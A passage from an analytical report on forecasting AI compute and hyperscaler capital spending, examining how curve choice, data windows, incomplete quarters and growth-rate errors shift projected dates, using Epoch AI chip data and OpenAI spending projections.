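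*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* analyses a standard model of how customers take up a new product. It shows mathematically that when few people adopt the product without prompting from others, nobody can predict the eventual number of customers until at least two thirds of the way to the date when new adoptions peak. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) reports that fits to data from before the inflection point may fail altogether or have very wide error estimates, and that a few points spread along the whole curve are more useful than many at one end. When a trend is still rising steeply, forecasters don't yet have data from the later part of the curve.

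### Knowing that growth must slow

No company can spend more than the world's entire income, so any exponential trend in spending has to flatten. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that this is nearly useless for forecasting, because it doesn't show when the trend will flatten. His examples include official energy forecasts that predicted year after year that solar installation would level off, while it kept growing, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off too soon.

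A recent example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and estimates each one's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to these data in February 2026 and put one inflection point just after September 2024 and another in the near future. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fit to put them there whatever the true trend. According to the paper, its comparison with METR's exponential curve isn't rigorous, since the S-curve model has more parameters. METR's chart still showed an exponential rise when its last point was added in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which disputes other aspects of how METR measures the trend.

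Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for a process that nobody understands. Under this law, a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend lasts less than two. The trend in hyperscaler capex is about three and a half years old, so the same rule gives a median of three and a half more years and a 22% chance of a change within one. These odds depend on the starting date, which is often a judgment call. If the present capex boom is treated as the continuation of an older one that began in 2019, the median would double to seven years.

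Much is also known about compute spending. Alexander accepts that forecasters should estimate limits directly where they can, as an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. A similar point comes up in a discussion under *All exponentials are eventually s curves*. One participant argues that a model with a bend is better than one without, because the bend will come eventually. The reply is that the bend helps only if there is a principled reason to put it in a particular place, and that most attempts to place it have been far off.

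Limited money is one such reason. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, published by Jeffrey Heninger in September 2025, extends the growth of the capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. By July 2027 the three would have received about $780 billion, over 60% of all the venture capital under management in the United States. By July 2033 Anthropic alone would have received $520 trillion, more than the world's total wealth. Companies could get past the venture capital limit by borrowing or turning to sovereign wealth funds, but they could not raise more than the world's total wealth unless AI itself created enormous new wealth. Together these limits rule out many curves, but they don't show when growth will slow.

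### OpenAI's own projection

A company's plans are also evidence about the bend. A comment on Heninger's post pointed to newly reported projections of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D), which includes training models but not running them for customers. The commenter said this spending would grow more slowly than an exponential and even more slowly than a straight line, rising most steeply in 2026 and visibly levelling off within two or three years.

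Figures reported at about the same time support this. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives training costs of just over $9 billion for 2025 and $19 billion for 2026, and revenue of about $200 billion for 2030. According to the comment, R&D would take about 45% of revenue in 2030, and around $40 billion of that R&D spending would go to things other than compute. That leaves about $50 billion for R&D compute. The cost would roughly double in 2026 and then grow by an average of 27% a year. Adding $10 billion every year, as in 2026, would bring it to $59 billion by 2030.

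A few months later, OpenAI projected training costs of $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast as AI*. Digital Today, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives $121 billion for research compute in 2028. Both reports also put OpenAI's 2028 cash burn at $85 billion, so they probably describe the same projection. If so, about $220 billion remains for 2029 and 2030 together, an average of $110 billion a year.

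| R&D compute cost, $ billion | Projection of September 2025 | Projection of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9 | – |
| 2026 | 19 | 32 |
| 2027 | – | 65 |
| 2028 | – | 121 |
| 2029 | – | about 110 |
| 2030 | about 50 | about 110 |

The newer projection is a clear S-curve, in which spending roughly doubles in each of two years and then stops growing. Within about half a year, the projected level at which spending flattens more than doubled, and the steepest rise moved from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI's total compute plans have since risen again, according to an investor presentation reported in Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That total includes the cost of running models, so the R&D part may have changed by more or less than the total did.

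OpenAI's near-term projections have been more accurate. TechSpot reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, $10.59 billion out of its R&D budget in 2025, a little more than the $9 billion it had projected for training. The projected costs flatten in the distant years, and there are reasons to discount that flattening. A company that is raising money needs to show investors a date when income will exceed costs, and a projection in which compute costs kept doubling would have no such date. OpenAI's total compute costs rose from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is an average of 2.3x a year.

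The choice of units affects how sharp the bend looks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's September 2025 spending projections from dollars into numbers of calculations, assuming that calculations per dollar would keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. On their logarithmic chart, OpenAI's R&D compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. Their trend starts from the fitted line, while the company's projection starts from the last actual figure, so the two differ in level from 2025 to 2027. This difference didn't affect their analysis, which needed only the slope, but it would shift any crossing date.

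### Choosing between curves

The easiest way to test a curve's shape is to check the residuals, the gaps between the data and the curve. If the shape is right, the data should scatter randomly above and below the curve. Long runs on one side, like those in the chip sales data, suggest that it is wrong. But passing this test proves little. In simulations by the forecasting researchers Meade and Islam, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, goodness of fit alone was a poor guide to which curve had generated the data. A curve with more parameters will always fit the past at least as well as a simpler version of itself.

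Predicting data that was not used to fit the curve is a harder test. Suppose a forecaster had fitted chip sales only up to the third quarter of 2024 and projected them one year ahead, to the quarter when sales were 3.9 million H100e.

| Curve | Projection, million H100e | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.8 | 55% too low |
| Exponential | 7.1 | 83% too high |
| Exponential with quadratic term | 9.5 | 144% too high |
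| Exponential, 2024 data only | 2.9 | 24% too low |

The quadratic curve does worst. Fitted to the shorter series, it bends upward and projects accelerating growth, but with four more quarters of data it projects a slowdown. Whether the linear or the exponential curve does better depends on how error is measured. The linear projection is closer in units, missing by 2.1 million against 3.2 million, but the exponential is closer as a ratio, at 1.8 times too high against 2.2 times too low. The best result comes from a line through three quarters, which few forecasters would have trusted at the time. The test also covers only one held-out year, and a forecaster who tries enough curves will find one that matches that year by luck.

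Growth is exponential when it is proportional to size. An epidemic grows this way because every infected person infects others. Compute spending would too if each year's hardware earned enough to pay for a fixed multiple of itself the next year. The hyperscalers' hardware has not earned that much so far, since their capex has been growing much faster than their operating cash flow. Once capex exceeds cash flow, it can keep growing by a constant factor only if lenders and investors supply a rising share of the money, or if the companies' income starts to grow much faster.

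## Choosing the years to fit

In the one-year test above, a line fitted to 2024 alone came closer to the next year's sales than a line fitted to the whole series. Both lines came from the same table and assumed exponential growth, so only the data window differed. The window also accounts for much of the spread in published growth rates. Epoch AI alone has published these three:

| Growth per year | Quantity | Chips counted | Years |
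|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Installed stock, minus failed chips | Nvidia only | 2019–2024 |
| about 6x | New capacity sold per quarter | All major designers | 2023 |
| about 2.5x | New capacity sold per quarter | All major designers | Since 2024 |

The two lower rows come from Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate and describe the same quantity, so the drop from 6x to 2.5x comes mainly from the choice of years. The 2.3x figure covers different years, but it also measures a stock instead of a flow and includes only Nvidia, so it is close to 2.5x partly by coincidence.

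### Nvidia's installed stock since 2019

To estimate the stock, Epoch AI started with its list of AI data centres, which covers about a fifth of what Nvidia's customers spent. The researchers scaled up the chips on the list to match Nvidia's revenue, assumed that chips start running three months after sale, and removed chips as they failed, after five years on average. They then resampled the data centres 500 times and refitted the trend each time, which gave a 90% interval of 2.2x to 2.5x. Under other assumptions about prices, delays, lifespans and missing sites, the estimate stayed between 2.1x and 2.4x.

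None of these checks changed the starting year. In Epoch AI's table, the stock grew by an average of 2.3x a year from the end of 2018 to the end of 2024, but by 2.8x a year from the end of 2017, which is well outside the interval. Epoch AI had a good reason to start in 2019, because it had collected data on only the largest sites for earlier years. Even so, the narrow interval reflects uncertainty about the data centres and does not include uncertainty about which years to fit.

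Comparing Nvidia's stock with its sales over the same two years separates the effect of choosing which years to fit from the effect of choosing which quantity to measure. The sales figures come from the table Epoch AI published in January 2026.

| Nvidia's growth factor | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, year-end to year-end | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| New capacity, fourth quarter to fourth quarter | 5.8 | 2.8 |

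Growth in sales halved while growth in the installed stock sped up, so a forecaster could correctly have reported either a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on the measure. At the end of 2022, Nvidia's customers had about 850,000 H100e installed, mostly from the A100 generation, which preceded the H100. The chips that started running in 2023 added roughly 720,000 H100e, less than the existing stock, because the surge in sales had only begun and the largest quarter's chips were not yet installed. In 2024, about 2.5 million H100e more started running, 1.8 times the stock at the start of that year.

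### One table, many growth rates

The next table compares growth in the same quantity over different years. The growth factors come from log-linear fits to the quarterly totals in Epoch AI's January table, listed in the previous section, and are not Epoch AI's own estimates.

| Data window | Quarters | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2022 – Sep 2025 | 14 | 3.9x | 3.5–4.3x |
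| Oct 2022 – Sep 2025 | 12 | 4.0x | 3.5–4.5x |
| Apr 2023 – Sep 2025 | 10 | 3.3x | 3.0–3.7x |
| Jan 2024 – Sep 2025 | 7 | 2.7x | 2.5–3.0x |
| Jan 2023 – Dec 2023 | 4 | 7.5x | 3.3–17x |

The interval for all fourteen quarters does not overlap the interval for the last seven. Each describes the scatter around its own line and is calculated by assuming that growth was constant throughout that window, which can't be true of both windows.

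The four quarters of 2023 give an interval too wide to be of much use. The 7.5x estimate is also higher than Epoch AI's "roughly 6x", but there are several reasonable ways to measure a single year's growth. Capacity sold in the last quarter of 2023 was 5.9 times that of the last quarter of 2022. The fitted line is steeper because it uses only the 2023 quarters, and most of the surge came between the first and third of these.

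### Incomplete quarters

In the January table, the last quarter of 2025 is missing most of Nvidia's and Google's sales and all of AMD's. Treating it as a full quarter lowers the growth estimate more for a short window than for a long one. Estimated growth since April 2022 drops from 3.9x to 3.4x, while growth since January 2024 drops from 2.7x to 1.8x. The last point in any series strongly affects the fitted slope, and its effect is larger when there are fewer other points.

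Epoch AI's later figures for the complete quarter show that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips, up from about $51 billion the quarter before. If capacity rose only as fast as spending, the fit from January 2024 gives 2.6x. The apparent collapse in growth was therefore due to the missing weeks.

The first quarter in a series can also be incomplete. Nvidia's figures for early 2022 begin on 31 January, so that quarter is missing its first month. A starting value that is too low makes growth look faster. An incomplete final quarter has the opposite effect, but the two errors don't reliably cancel, because the missing portions are rarely the same size.

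### Companies that join the data partway

When AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the table in early 2024, total capacity appears to jump 73% from the quarter before, but for Nvidia and Google alone the increase was 30%. The size of the apparent slowdown depends on which companies the fit includes:

| Companies included | Apr 2022 – Sep 2025 | Jan 2024 – Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.9x | 2.7x |
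| Nvidia and Google | 3.6x | 2.9x |
| Nvidia | 3.3x | 2.7x |

The five companies' combined sales growth looks much slower since 2024 than over the whole period. The gap is about half as large on a logarithmic scale for Nvidia alone, the only company covered from start to finish. Much of the apparent slowdown in the total therefore comes from how Epoch AI assembled the data. Nvidia's sales can't establish the true size of the slowdown either, because its competitors may have grown faster or slower than it did before 2024. Fitting only the data from January 2024 onward avoids the problem, because all five companies are included from the first quarter.

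Revisions to the data can also change growth rates. Epoch AI dated its 3.3x estimate 9 January 2026 but generated most of the rows in the accompanying table on 28 January, so the two may rest on different versions of the data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a revision at the end of January raised the estimated computing capacity of Google's chips by 36%, but their estimated number by only about 5%, because the researchers had concluded that Google switched to each new generation of chips sooner than they had assumed. This kind of revision affects some quarters more than others, which changes the slope of the trend.

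Epoch AI later lowered its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but this matters less. If every quarter's estimate falls by the same proportion, growth since January 2024 stays at 2.7x.

### The surge of 2023

Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of 2023 to demand for training and running models after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, with Nvidia's new H100 supplying most of the capacity. More money and better chips both contributed, and the January table makes it possible to separate them for Nvidia:

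| Year to the third quarter of | Spending | Capacity per dollar | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.4x | 1.4x | 4.6x |
| 2024 | 2.5x | 1.0x | 2.4x |
| 2025 | 1.7x | 1.7x | 2.9x |

Most of the surge came from higher spending. Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing hardware supports this. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it grew 3.4x, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next, and then 2.6x, to $102.3 billion in the year after that.

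A jump of that kind is hard to repeat. Companies that had bought few AI chips suddenly wanted many, and Nvidia started from a small base. Extending the 2023 trend assumes a comparable change in demand every year. Leaving 2023 out has the opposite drawback of assuming that no such change will happen again.

### Gaps between chip generations

Capacity per dollar improves in steps, as new generations of chips arrive. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, the H100 in late 2022 and its Blackwell chips in late 2024, roughly two years apart. In the year to the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia had no new generation to sell in volume, and capacity per dollar stayed flat. Over the next year it rose by two thirds because buyers moved to Blackwell.

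The table probably overstates the pause slightly. It values every H100 at $25,000, but in Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales, the average price falls from about $30,700 in 2023 to $28,200 in 2024. At those prices, spending grew slightly more slowly in 2024 than the table shows, and capacity per dollar improved slightly.

Suppose that spending grows by a steady 70% a year and chips improve by an average of 30% a year, but the improvement arrives all at once every second year. Capacity then grows 2.9x in a year with a new generation and 1.7x in a year without one, for an average of 2.2x. A trend fitted to a single year would therefore be too high or too low. A two-year window would include one new generation wherever it began, so two years, or a multiple of two years, is a sensible length for fitting a trend in capacity. Trends in spending need this precaution less, though buyers may delay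 orders when they know a better chip is coming.

The latest estimates end at an awkward point in this cycle, the close of Nvidia's fiscal quarter in July 2026. They include the whole move to Blackwell but none of the gain from the next generation, Rubin, which Nvidia recently began shipping but had not booked any sales of by then.

### Starting at a memorable event

Forecasters often start a trend at a famous event. Epoch AI's capex projection starts just after the release of GPT-4, and its article on the same data has GPT-4 in the title. For chip sales, the choice of event changes the estimated growth rate considerably. Starting the fit in the fourth quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT was released, gives growth of 4.0x a year. Starting it two quarters later, in the first full quarter after GPT-4's release, gives 3.3x.

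Such dates can make sense if an event changed what buyers wanted, because older data then describe a market that no longer exists. But sales respond with a delay. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and the capacity Nvidia sold rose only from 77,000 H100e in that quarter to 92,000 in the next, then more than doubled to 212,000. A forecaster who wanted the trend after the change in demand should have started the fit in spring 2023 or later, when customers' orders had begun to turn into deliveries.

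Some events are also data points in the series the forecaster is measuring. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since the launch of Colossus 1, a site built by Elon Musk's AI company. Colossus 1 took the record with 100,000 H100e in early September 2024. The previous record holder, a Google site, had 80,000 three weeks earlier. By late June 2025 the record was 300,000. The record grew 3.9x a year measured from Colossus 1 and 4.6x a year measured from the Google site. A trend that starts at a new record tends to show slower growth, because its starting point is higher than anything before it.

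### Whether growth is still slowing

In October 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since the start of 2024, but it was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The researchers added that a slowdown might also reflect the lull before Rubin.

With so few quarters, a test of this kind can miss a large change in the growth rate. A fit that allows the rate to change gradually shows almost no change over the seven quarters from January 2024 to September 2025, but its 90% interval includes both a slowdown from about 4x a year to under 2x and an acceleration from under 2x to about 4x. Epoch AI's October estimate used more quarters and could detect smaller changes, but not finding a significant slowdown is still only weak evidence that growth is steady.

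Later figures show little sign of a slowdown. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that rated computing capacity grew 2.6x in one year, almost the same as the trend since 2024.

Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled from about 1 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026 to 2 million in the third. At that pace, shipments would grow 16-fold in a year. But the January table has Google's chips at 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. If later revisions did not change that number much, shipments rose by about a quarter in nine months and then doubled in three, growing 2.5x over the year and matching the trend for the whole market.

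If worldwide sales followed the 2.5x trend, they would have risen by about 2 million H100e between those two quarters, so Google's extra million could have supplied half of the increase. Epoch AI says the doubling helped to sustain the 2.5x growth, so a forecaster who also treats it as evidence that growth is speeding up would be counting it twice.

According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion in its latest reported quarter, up 221% from a year earlier, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the next one. That would be an increase of 30% in a quarter, compared with 26% a quarter for growth of 2.5x a year. This is only loosely comparable with the trend in H100e, because Broadcom also makes chips for customers other than Google, and revenue can rise without a matching rise in capacity.

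### Rules for choosing a window

A rolling window shows how much an estimate depends on its dates. The forecaster fixes the length, fits the trend, moves the window forward by one quarter and fits it again. These are the results for two-year windows in the January table, with all five companies and with Nvidia alone:

| Eight quarters ending | All five companies | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 4.8x | 4.0x |
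| Apr–Jun 2024 | 5.5x | 4.3x |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 5.2x | 4.2x |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 4.5x | 3.7x |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 3.7x | 3.0x |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 3.3x | 2.7x |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 3.0x | 2.7x |

Both columns fall as the surge of 2023 drops out of the window. Nvidia's growth then settles at 2.7x, while growth for the five companies together still seems to be slowing. Each of these windows includes at least one quarter before the data covers AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which inflates growth in the total. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight quarters, so a smooth decline across several rows is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be.

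Forecasters should choose the window before they see the results, for example by always using the last eight complete quarters. Otherwise they can try several starting dates and keep the one that gives the answer they expected. The windows in the earlier table that end in September 2025 all have plausible justifications, but their results range from 2.7x to 4.0x. Anyone with a reason to use a different window, such as a change in the market, can report the standard window's result as well.

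Forecasters should also drop incomplete periods at both ends, or wait until the figures are complete. Waiting means doing without a quarter or so of data at most, whereas including the incomplete quarter cut the estimated growth since 2024 by a third. If a company joins the data partway through, forecasters can start the window at that point or repeat the fit without the company. Since published tables change, it helps to keep a copy of the version used for each estimate. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a new growth rate reflects new sales or revisions to earlier figures.

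A projection should show the results for several reasonable windows instead of a single growth rate with a narrow interval. The best central estimate for new computing capacity at the end of 2026 is growth of 2.5x a year, because it comes from the most recent data and from a period in which all five companies are present. A reasonable range is 2.3x to 3.3x. The upper end is Nvidia's growth since spring 2022, which gives full weight to the surge of 2023. The lower end is the growth of Nvidia's installed stock since 2019. Installed stock is a different quantity from sales, but the two grow at the same rate when growth is steady, and this estimate covers more years than any other.

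## Turning a growth rate into a date, and how errors carry over

A growth factor gives a date only in combination with a starting level and a threshold. A quantity that starts at *y*₀ and grows by a factor *g* every year stands at *y*₀ × *g*ᵀ after *T* years. Setting that equal to the threshold *Y* and taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time for exponential growth:

*T* = ln(*Y*/*y*₀) / ln *g*

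With linear growth, the quantity rises by a fixed amount *s* each year and stands at *y*₀ + *sT* after *T* years, so

*T* = (*Y* − *y*₀) / *s*

The company in the first section, which started at $100 million, would reach $1 billion in ln 10/ln 2 = 3.3 years if its spending doubled every year, or in 900/100 = 9 years if it rose by $100 million a year.

### Errors in the level and errors in growth

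Suppose the true starting level is *k* times the figure a forecaster used. The waiting time for exponential growth becomes

*T*′ = (ln(*Y*/*y*₀) − ln *k*) / ln *g* = *T* − ln *k*/ln *g*

An error in the estimated level of sales shifts every projected crossing date by the same amount, because the shift depends on the size of the error and the growth rate, not on the threshold. Epoch AI's early estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, for example, was 1.8 times too high. If sales grew 2.5x a year, an error of that size would make any projected date about eight months too early, whether sales had to double or grow a hundredfold.

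An error in the level moves the projected date more when growth is slower. A 10% error moves the date by about five weeks if growth is 2.5x a year, and by about two months if it is 1.7x. At 1.1x, the same error moves the date by exactly one year, because the quantity takes a year to grow 10%.

The same formula shows how much a difference in definitions shifts a projected date. The widest and narrowest capex totals for 2025 given earlier, $726 billion and $416 billion, differ by a factor of 1.75, which shifts the date by about a year at 70% growth. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) attributes roughly 75% of the five largest companies' capex directly to AI infrastructure. If that share stays constant, AI spending alone will reach any given level about half a year after total capex does.

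A wrong growth factor, by contrast, changes the waiting time by the same percentage for every threshold. This is because *T* × ln *g* equals ln(*Y*/*y*₀), so *T* is inversely proportional to ln *g*. The error in years is therefore larger for more distant thresholds. The table applies the formula to the growth factors that Epoch AI has published for chips.

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years to grow 10-fold | Years to grow 100-fold |
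|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Nvidia's installed stock, 2019–2024 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 2.5x | Capacity sold, since 2024 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2.7x | Low end of the January 2026 interval | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3.3x | January 2026 estimate | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 4.1x | High end of the January 2026 interval | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 6x | Capacity sold, 2023 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Raising the assumed annual growth rate from 2.5x to 3.3x shortens any wait by 23%, which is seven months for a tenfold increase and fourteen months for a hundredfold one. Across the whole table, the earliest and latest dates differ by a year and a half for a tenfold increase and by three years for a hundredfold one.

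Level errors therefore matter more in short projections, and growth errors matter more in long ones. They are equal when *T* = ln *k*/*δ*, where *δ* is the error in ln *g*. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips span a factor of about 2, so the true number might be higher or lower than the estimate by a factor of 1.4 (*k* = 1.4). If the growth factor might be 3.3 instead of 2.5, *δ* is 0.28 and the growth error becomes larger after about fifteen months, so better chip counts would do little to improve a projection to 2030.

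Errors carry over in the same way under linear growth, except that the error in the starting level is an amount instead of a ratio. If the slope is *s*, an error of *d* in the starting level moves the date by *d*/*s* for any threshold. A slope estimate that is 10% too low makes every projected wait 11% too long.

### Four fits to one series

Vanguard's chart gives a yearly total for hyperscaler capex from 2020 onwards:

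| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, $ billion | 97 | 131 | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 | 777 |

The 2026 figure is partly a forecast, but it is plausible. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five hyperscalers spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of that year. They would need to spend about $220 billion in the last quarter to reach Vanguard's figure, roughly what they spent in the third.

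A forecaster could reasonably fit this series with an exponential or a straight line, starting in 2020 or 2023. The dates below are this report's calculations from Vanguard's figures, not Vanguard's projections. Each date marks the start of a twelve-month period, so 2028.6 means the twelve months beginning in August 2028. The first calendar year above the threshold would then be 2029.

| Curve and data window | Growth per year | Fitted level in 2026 | Passes $1 trillion | Passes $3 trillion |
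|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2023–26 | 1.72x | $744 billion | 2026.5 | 2028.6 |
| Exponential, 2020–26 | 1.38x | $573 billion | 2027.7 | 2031.2 |
| Linear, 2023–26 | $204 billion | $704 billion | 2027.5 | 2037.2 |
| Linear, 2020–26 | $96 billion | $571 billion | 2030.5 | 2051.3 |

The four dates for $1 trillion fall within four years of one another, while those for $3 trillion span nearly 23 years. Changing the window moves the $3 trillion date by less than three years in the exponential projection but by fourteen in the linear one. A straight line starting in 2020 gives a lot of weight to the years when spending barely rose.

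The fits to the two longer windows are less credible, because their lines end far below actual spending and their projections for 2027 are already hard to believe. The linear fit gives $667 billion, which would be a cut of $110 billion from 2026, and the exponential fit gives $789 billion, almost no change. According to Fitzgerald, the largest spenders have told investors that their capex will "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more" in 2027, and a combined trillion dollars "seems likely".

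The choice between the two shorter fits is harder. The yearly increase in spending has about doubled each year, from $87 billion in 2024 to $175 billion in 2025 and $361 billion in 2026, which fits an exponential but not a straight line. For 2027, the exponential gives $1,277 billion and the straight line $908 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates 2027 spending company by company and arrives at $1,090 billion, almost exactly halfway between the two. That is 44% above the paper's 2026 figure, and if spending kept growing at that rate, it would pass $3 trillion at about 2029.8. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's chart stays flat at a little over $1 trillion and does not reach $3 trillion by 2030.

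### Anchors

Each projection in the table starts from the fitted line. A forecaster could instead keep the same slope but start from the latest figure, $777 billion. The next table shows the results of doing that, and of refitting the curves without 2026 because the year isn't over.

| Passes $3 trillion | From the fitted line | From the latest figure | Refitted without 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, from 2023 | 2028.6 | 2028.5 | 2029.0 |
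| Exponential, from 2020 | 2031.2 | 2030.2 | 2033.4 |
| Linear, from 2023 | 2037.2 | 2036.9 | 2044.8 |
| Linear, from 2020 | 2051.3 | 2049.1 | 2073.5 |

Starting each projection from the latest figure changes only its level, so the date for $1 trillion shifts by exactly as much as the date for $3 trillion. The shift is one month for the exponential that starts in 2023, which already passes close to the latest figure, and almost a year for the one that starts in 2020. This matters a good deal at $1 trillion, where all four dates now fall between 2026.5 and 2028.3, a range less than half as wide as the original.

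The fitted line is the better starting point for a projection when the last observation is a fluke, such as a quarter with one unusually large delivery. When the last few observations all lie on the same side of the line, the line is probably wrong and the latest figure is safer. Here the growth factor has risen every year, from 1.56 in 2024 to 1.73 and then 1.87, so there is little reason to expect spending to fall back to the line.

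Dropping 2026 has a much larger effect, especially on the straight lines. It moves the linear date from 2051.3 to 2073.5. A projection that shifts 22 years because of one observation has no practical value, even though the line is the least-squares fit. The date from the exponential that starts in 2023 moves by five months.

The latest figure can also be a poor anchor if it is a forecast. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. At 70% annual growth, that revision brings every crossing date forward by nine months. IEEE ComSoc's figure, from December 2025, was just over $600 billion. Replacing $777 billion with $600 billion in Vanguard's series lowers the annual growth factor since 2023 from 1.72 to 1.59 and delays the $3 trillion crossing from 2028.6 to 2029.4.

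Using another source's figures changes the date less than any of this does. Wachter and Wachter count $150 billion for 2023, $226 billion for 2024, $381 billion for 2025 and $755 billion for 2026. An exponential fitted to those four figures passes $3 trillion at 2028.7, about a month later than one fitted to Vanguard's.

A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, so changing its slope rotates it around the middle of the window, which is 2024.5 for the years 2023 to 2026. If the slope is too steep, the line is also too high by 2026, and both errors make the projected date too early. An error in the growth rate therefore builds up over the 4.1 years from 2024.5 to the crossing. If the projection starts from the latest figure instead, the error builds up over only the 2.6 years from 2026 to the crossing.

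### Why dates are skewed towards later ones

Dividing by an uncertain growth rate produces a lopsided range of dates. At Epoch AI's January estimate of 3.3x a year, a hundredfold increase takes 3.9 years. The ends of the interval, 4.1x and 2.7x, give 3.3 and 4.6 years. The early date is 0.6 years before the central one and the late date is 0.8 years after it, although the interval for ln *g* extends slightly further above the central estimate than below it.

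The skew in the projected date grows with the uncertainty in the growth rate. In the exponential fit to capex since 2023, ln *g* is 0.54, and spending passes $3 trillion after 2.6 years. If ln *g* were 50% higher, spending would grow 2.25x a year and pass that level after 1.7 years, ten months sooner. If it were 50% lower, spending would grow 1.31x a year and take 5.2 years, which is two years and seven months longer.

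As the growth factor falls toward 1, the wait grows without limit. The average of the possible dates is therefore a bad summary, because even a small probability that spending never reaches the threshold makes the average wait infinite. The median stays finite in that case. If the starting level is known, faster growth always means an earlier crossing, so the median growth factor gives the median date, and the ends of a 90% interval for growth give the ends of a 90% interval for the date, in reverse order.

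For the four-year capex fit, the 90% interval for the growth factor runs from 1.58 to 1.86. Rotating the line around its pivot to those two slopes gives $3 trillion dates of 2029.3 and 2028.0. The dates from the four fits span nearly 23 years, so the choice of curve and starting year affects the date much more than the scatter behind this interval does.

### Thresholds that move

Some thresholds grow while spending is catching up with them. If the threshold starts at *Y*₀ and grows by a factor *h* each year, the two curves meet when *y*₀ × *g*ᵀ = *Y*₀ × *h*ᵀ, so

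*T* = ln(*Y*₀/*y*₀) / (ln *g* − ln *h*)

The wait now depends on the difference between two growth rates. When the rates are close, the formula's denominator is near zero, and a small change in either rate can move the date by decades. The date is less sensitive to such changes when the rates are far apart. The table shows how long spending takes to reach a threshold that starts at twice its level.

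| Spending growth | Fixed threshold | Threshold growing 23% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 12.5 years |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 43 years |
| 23% | 3.3 years | never |

Slowing growth from 30% to 25% delays the projected date by less than six months with the fixed threshold and by thirty years with the moving one. Errors in the starting level also matter more with the moving threshold, because an error of a factor of *k* shifts the date by ln *k*/(ln *g* − ln *h*).

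A threshold set as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) rises as GDP grows, but slowly enough to have little effect on the projected date. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.6% of US GDP in 2022, 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, assuming that GDP grows 3% a year in current dollars. With GDP growing at that rate, capex that started at 2.4% of GDP and grew 70% a year would reach 5% after 1.46 years, compared with 1.38 years if GDP did not grow at all. Their figures imply that GDP grew about 7% a year between 2022 and 2024, and growth at that rate would delay the date by another six weeks.

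If AI sped up economic growth, the threshold of 10% of GDP would rise faster, and capex would take longer to reach it. In the most extreme of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, AI adds 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that is about 12% a year, which would delay capex reaching the threshold by about ten months.

The projected date depends more on how the spending share is defined than on how GDP changes. Wachter and Wachter divide worldwide spending by one country's GDP, and they warn that the ratio is approximate. Epoch AI counts only investment inside the United States. To separate AI from ordinary computing, it extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP, attributes everything above that trend to AI, and then adds data centre construction and networking equipment. Epoch AI found that AI infrastructure, measured this way, made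 up about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The hyperscalers' worldwide capex that quarter, at an annual rate, was about 2.0% of GDP. If both series grew 70% a year, the narrower one would reach any given share nearly two years after the broader one.

### When capex overtook cash flow

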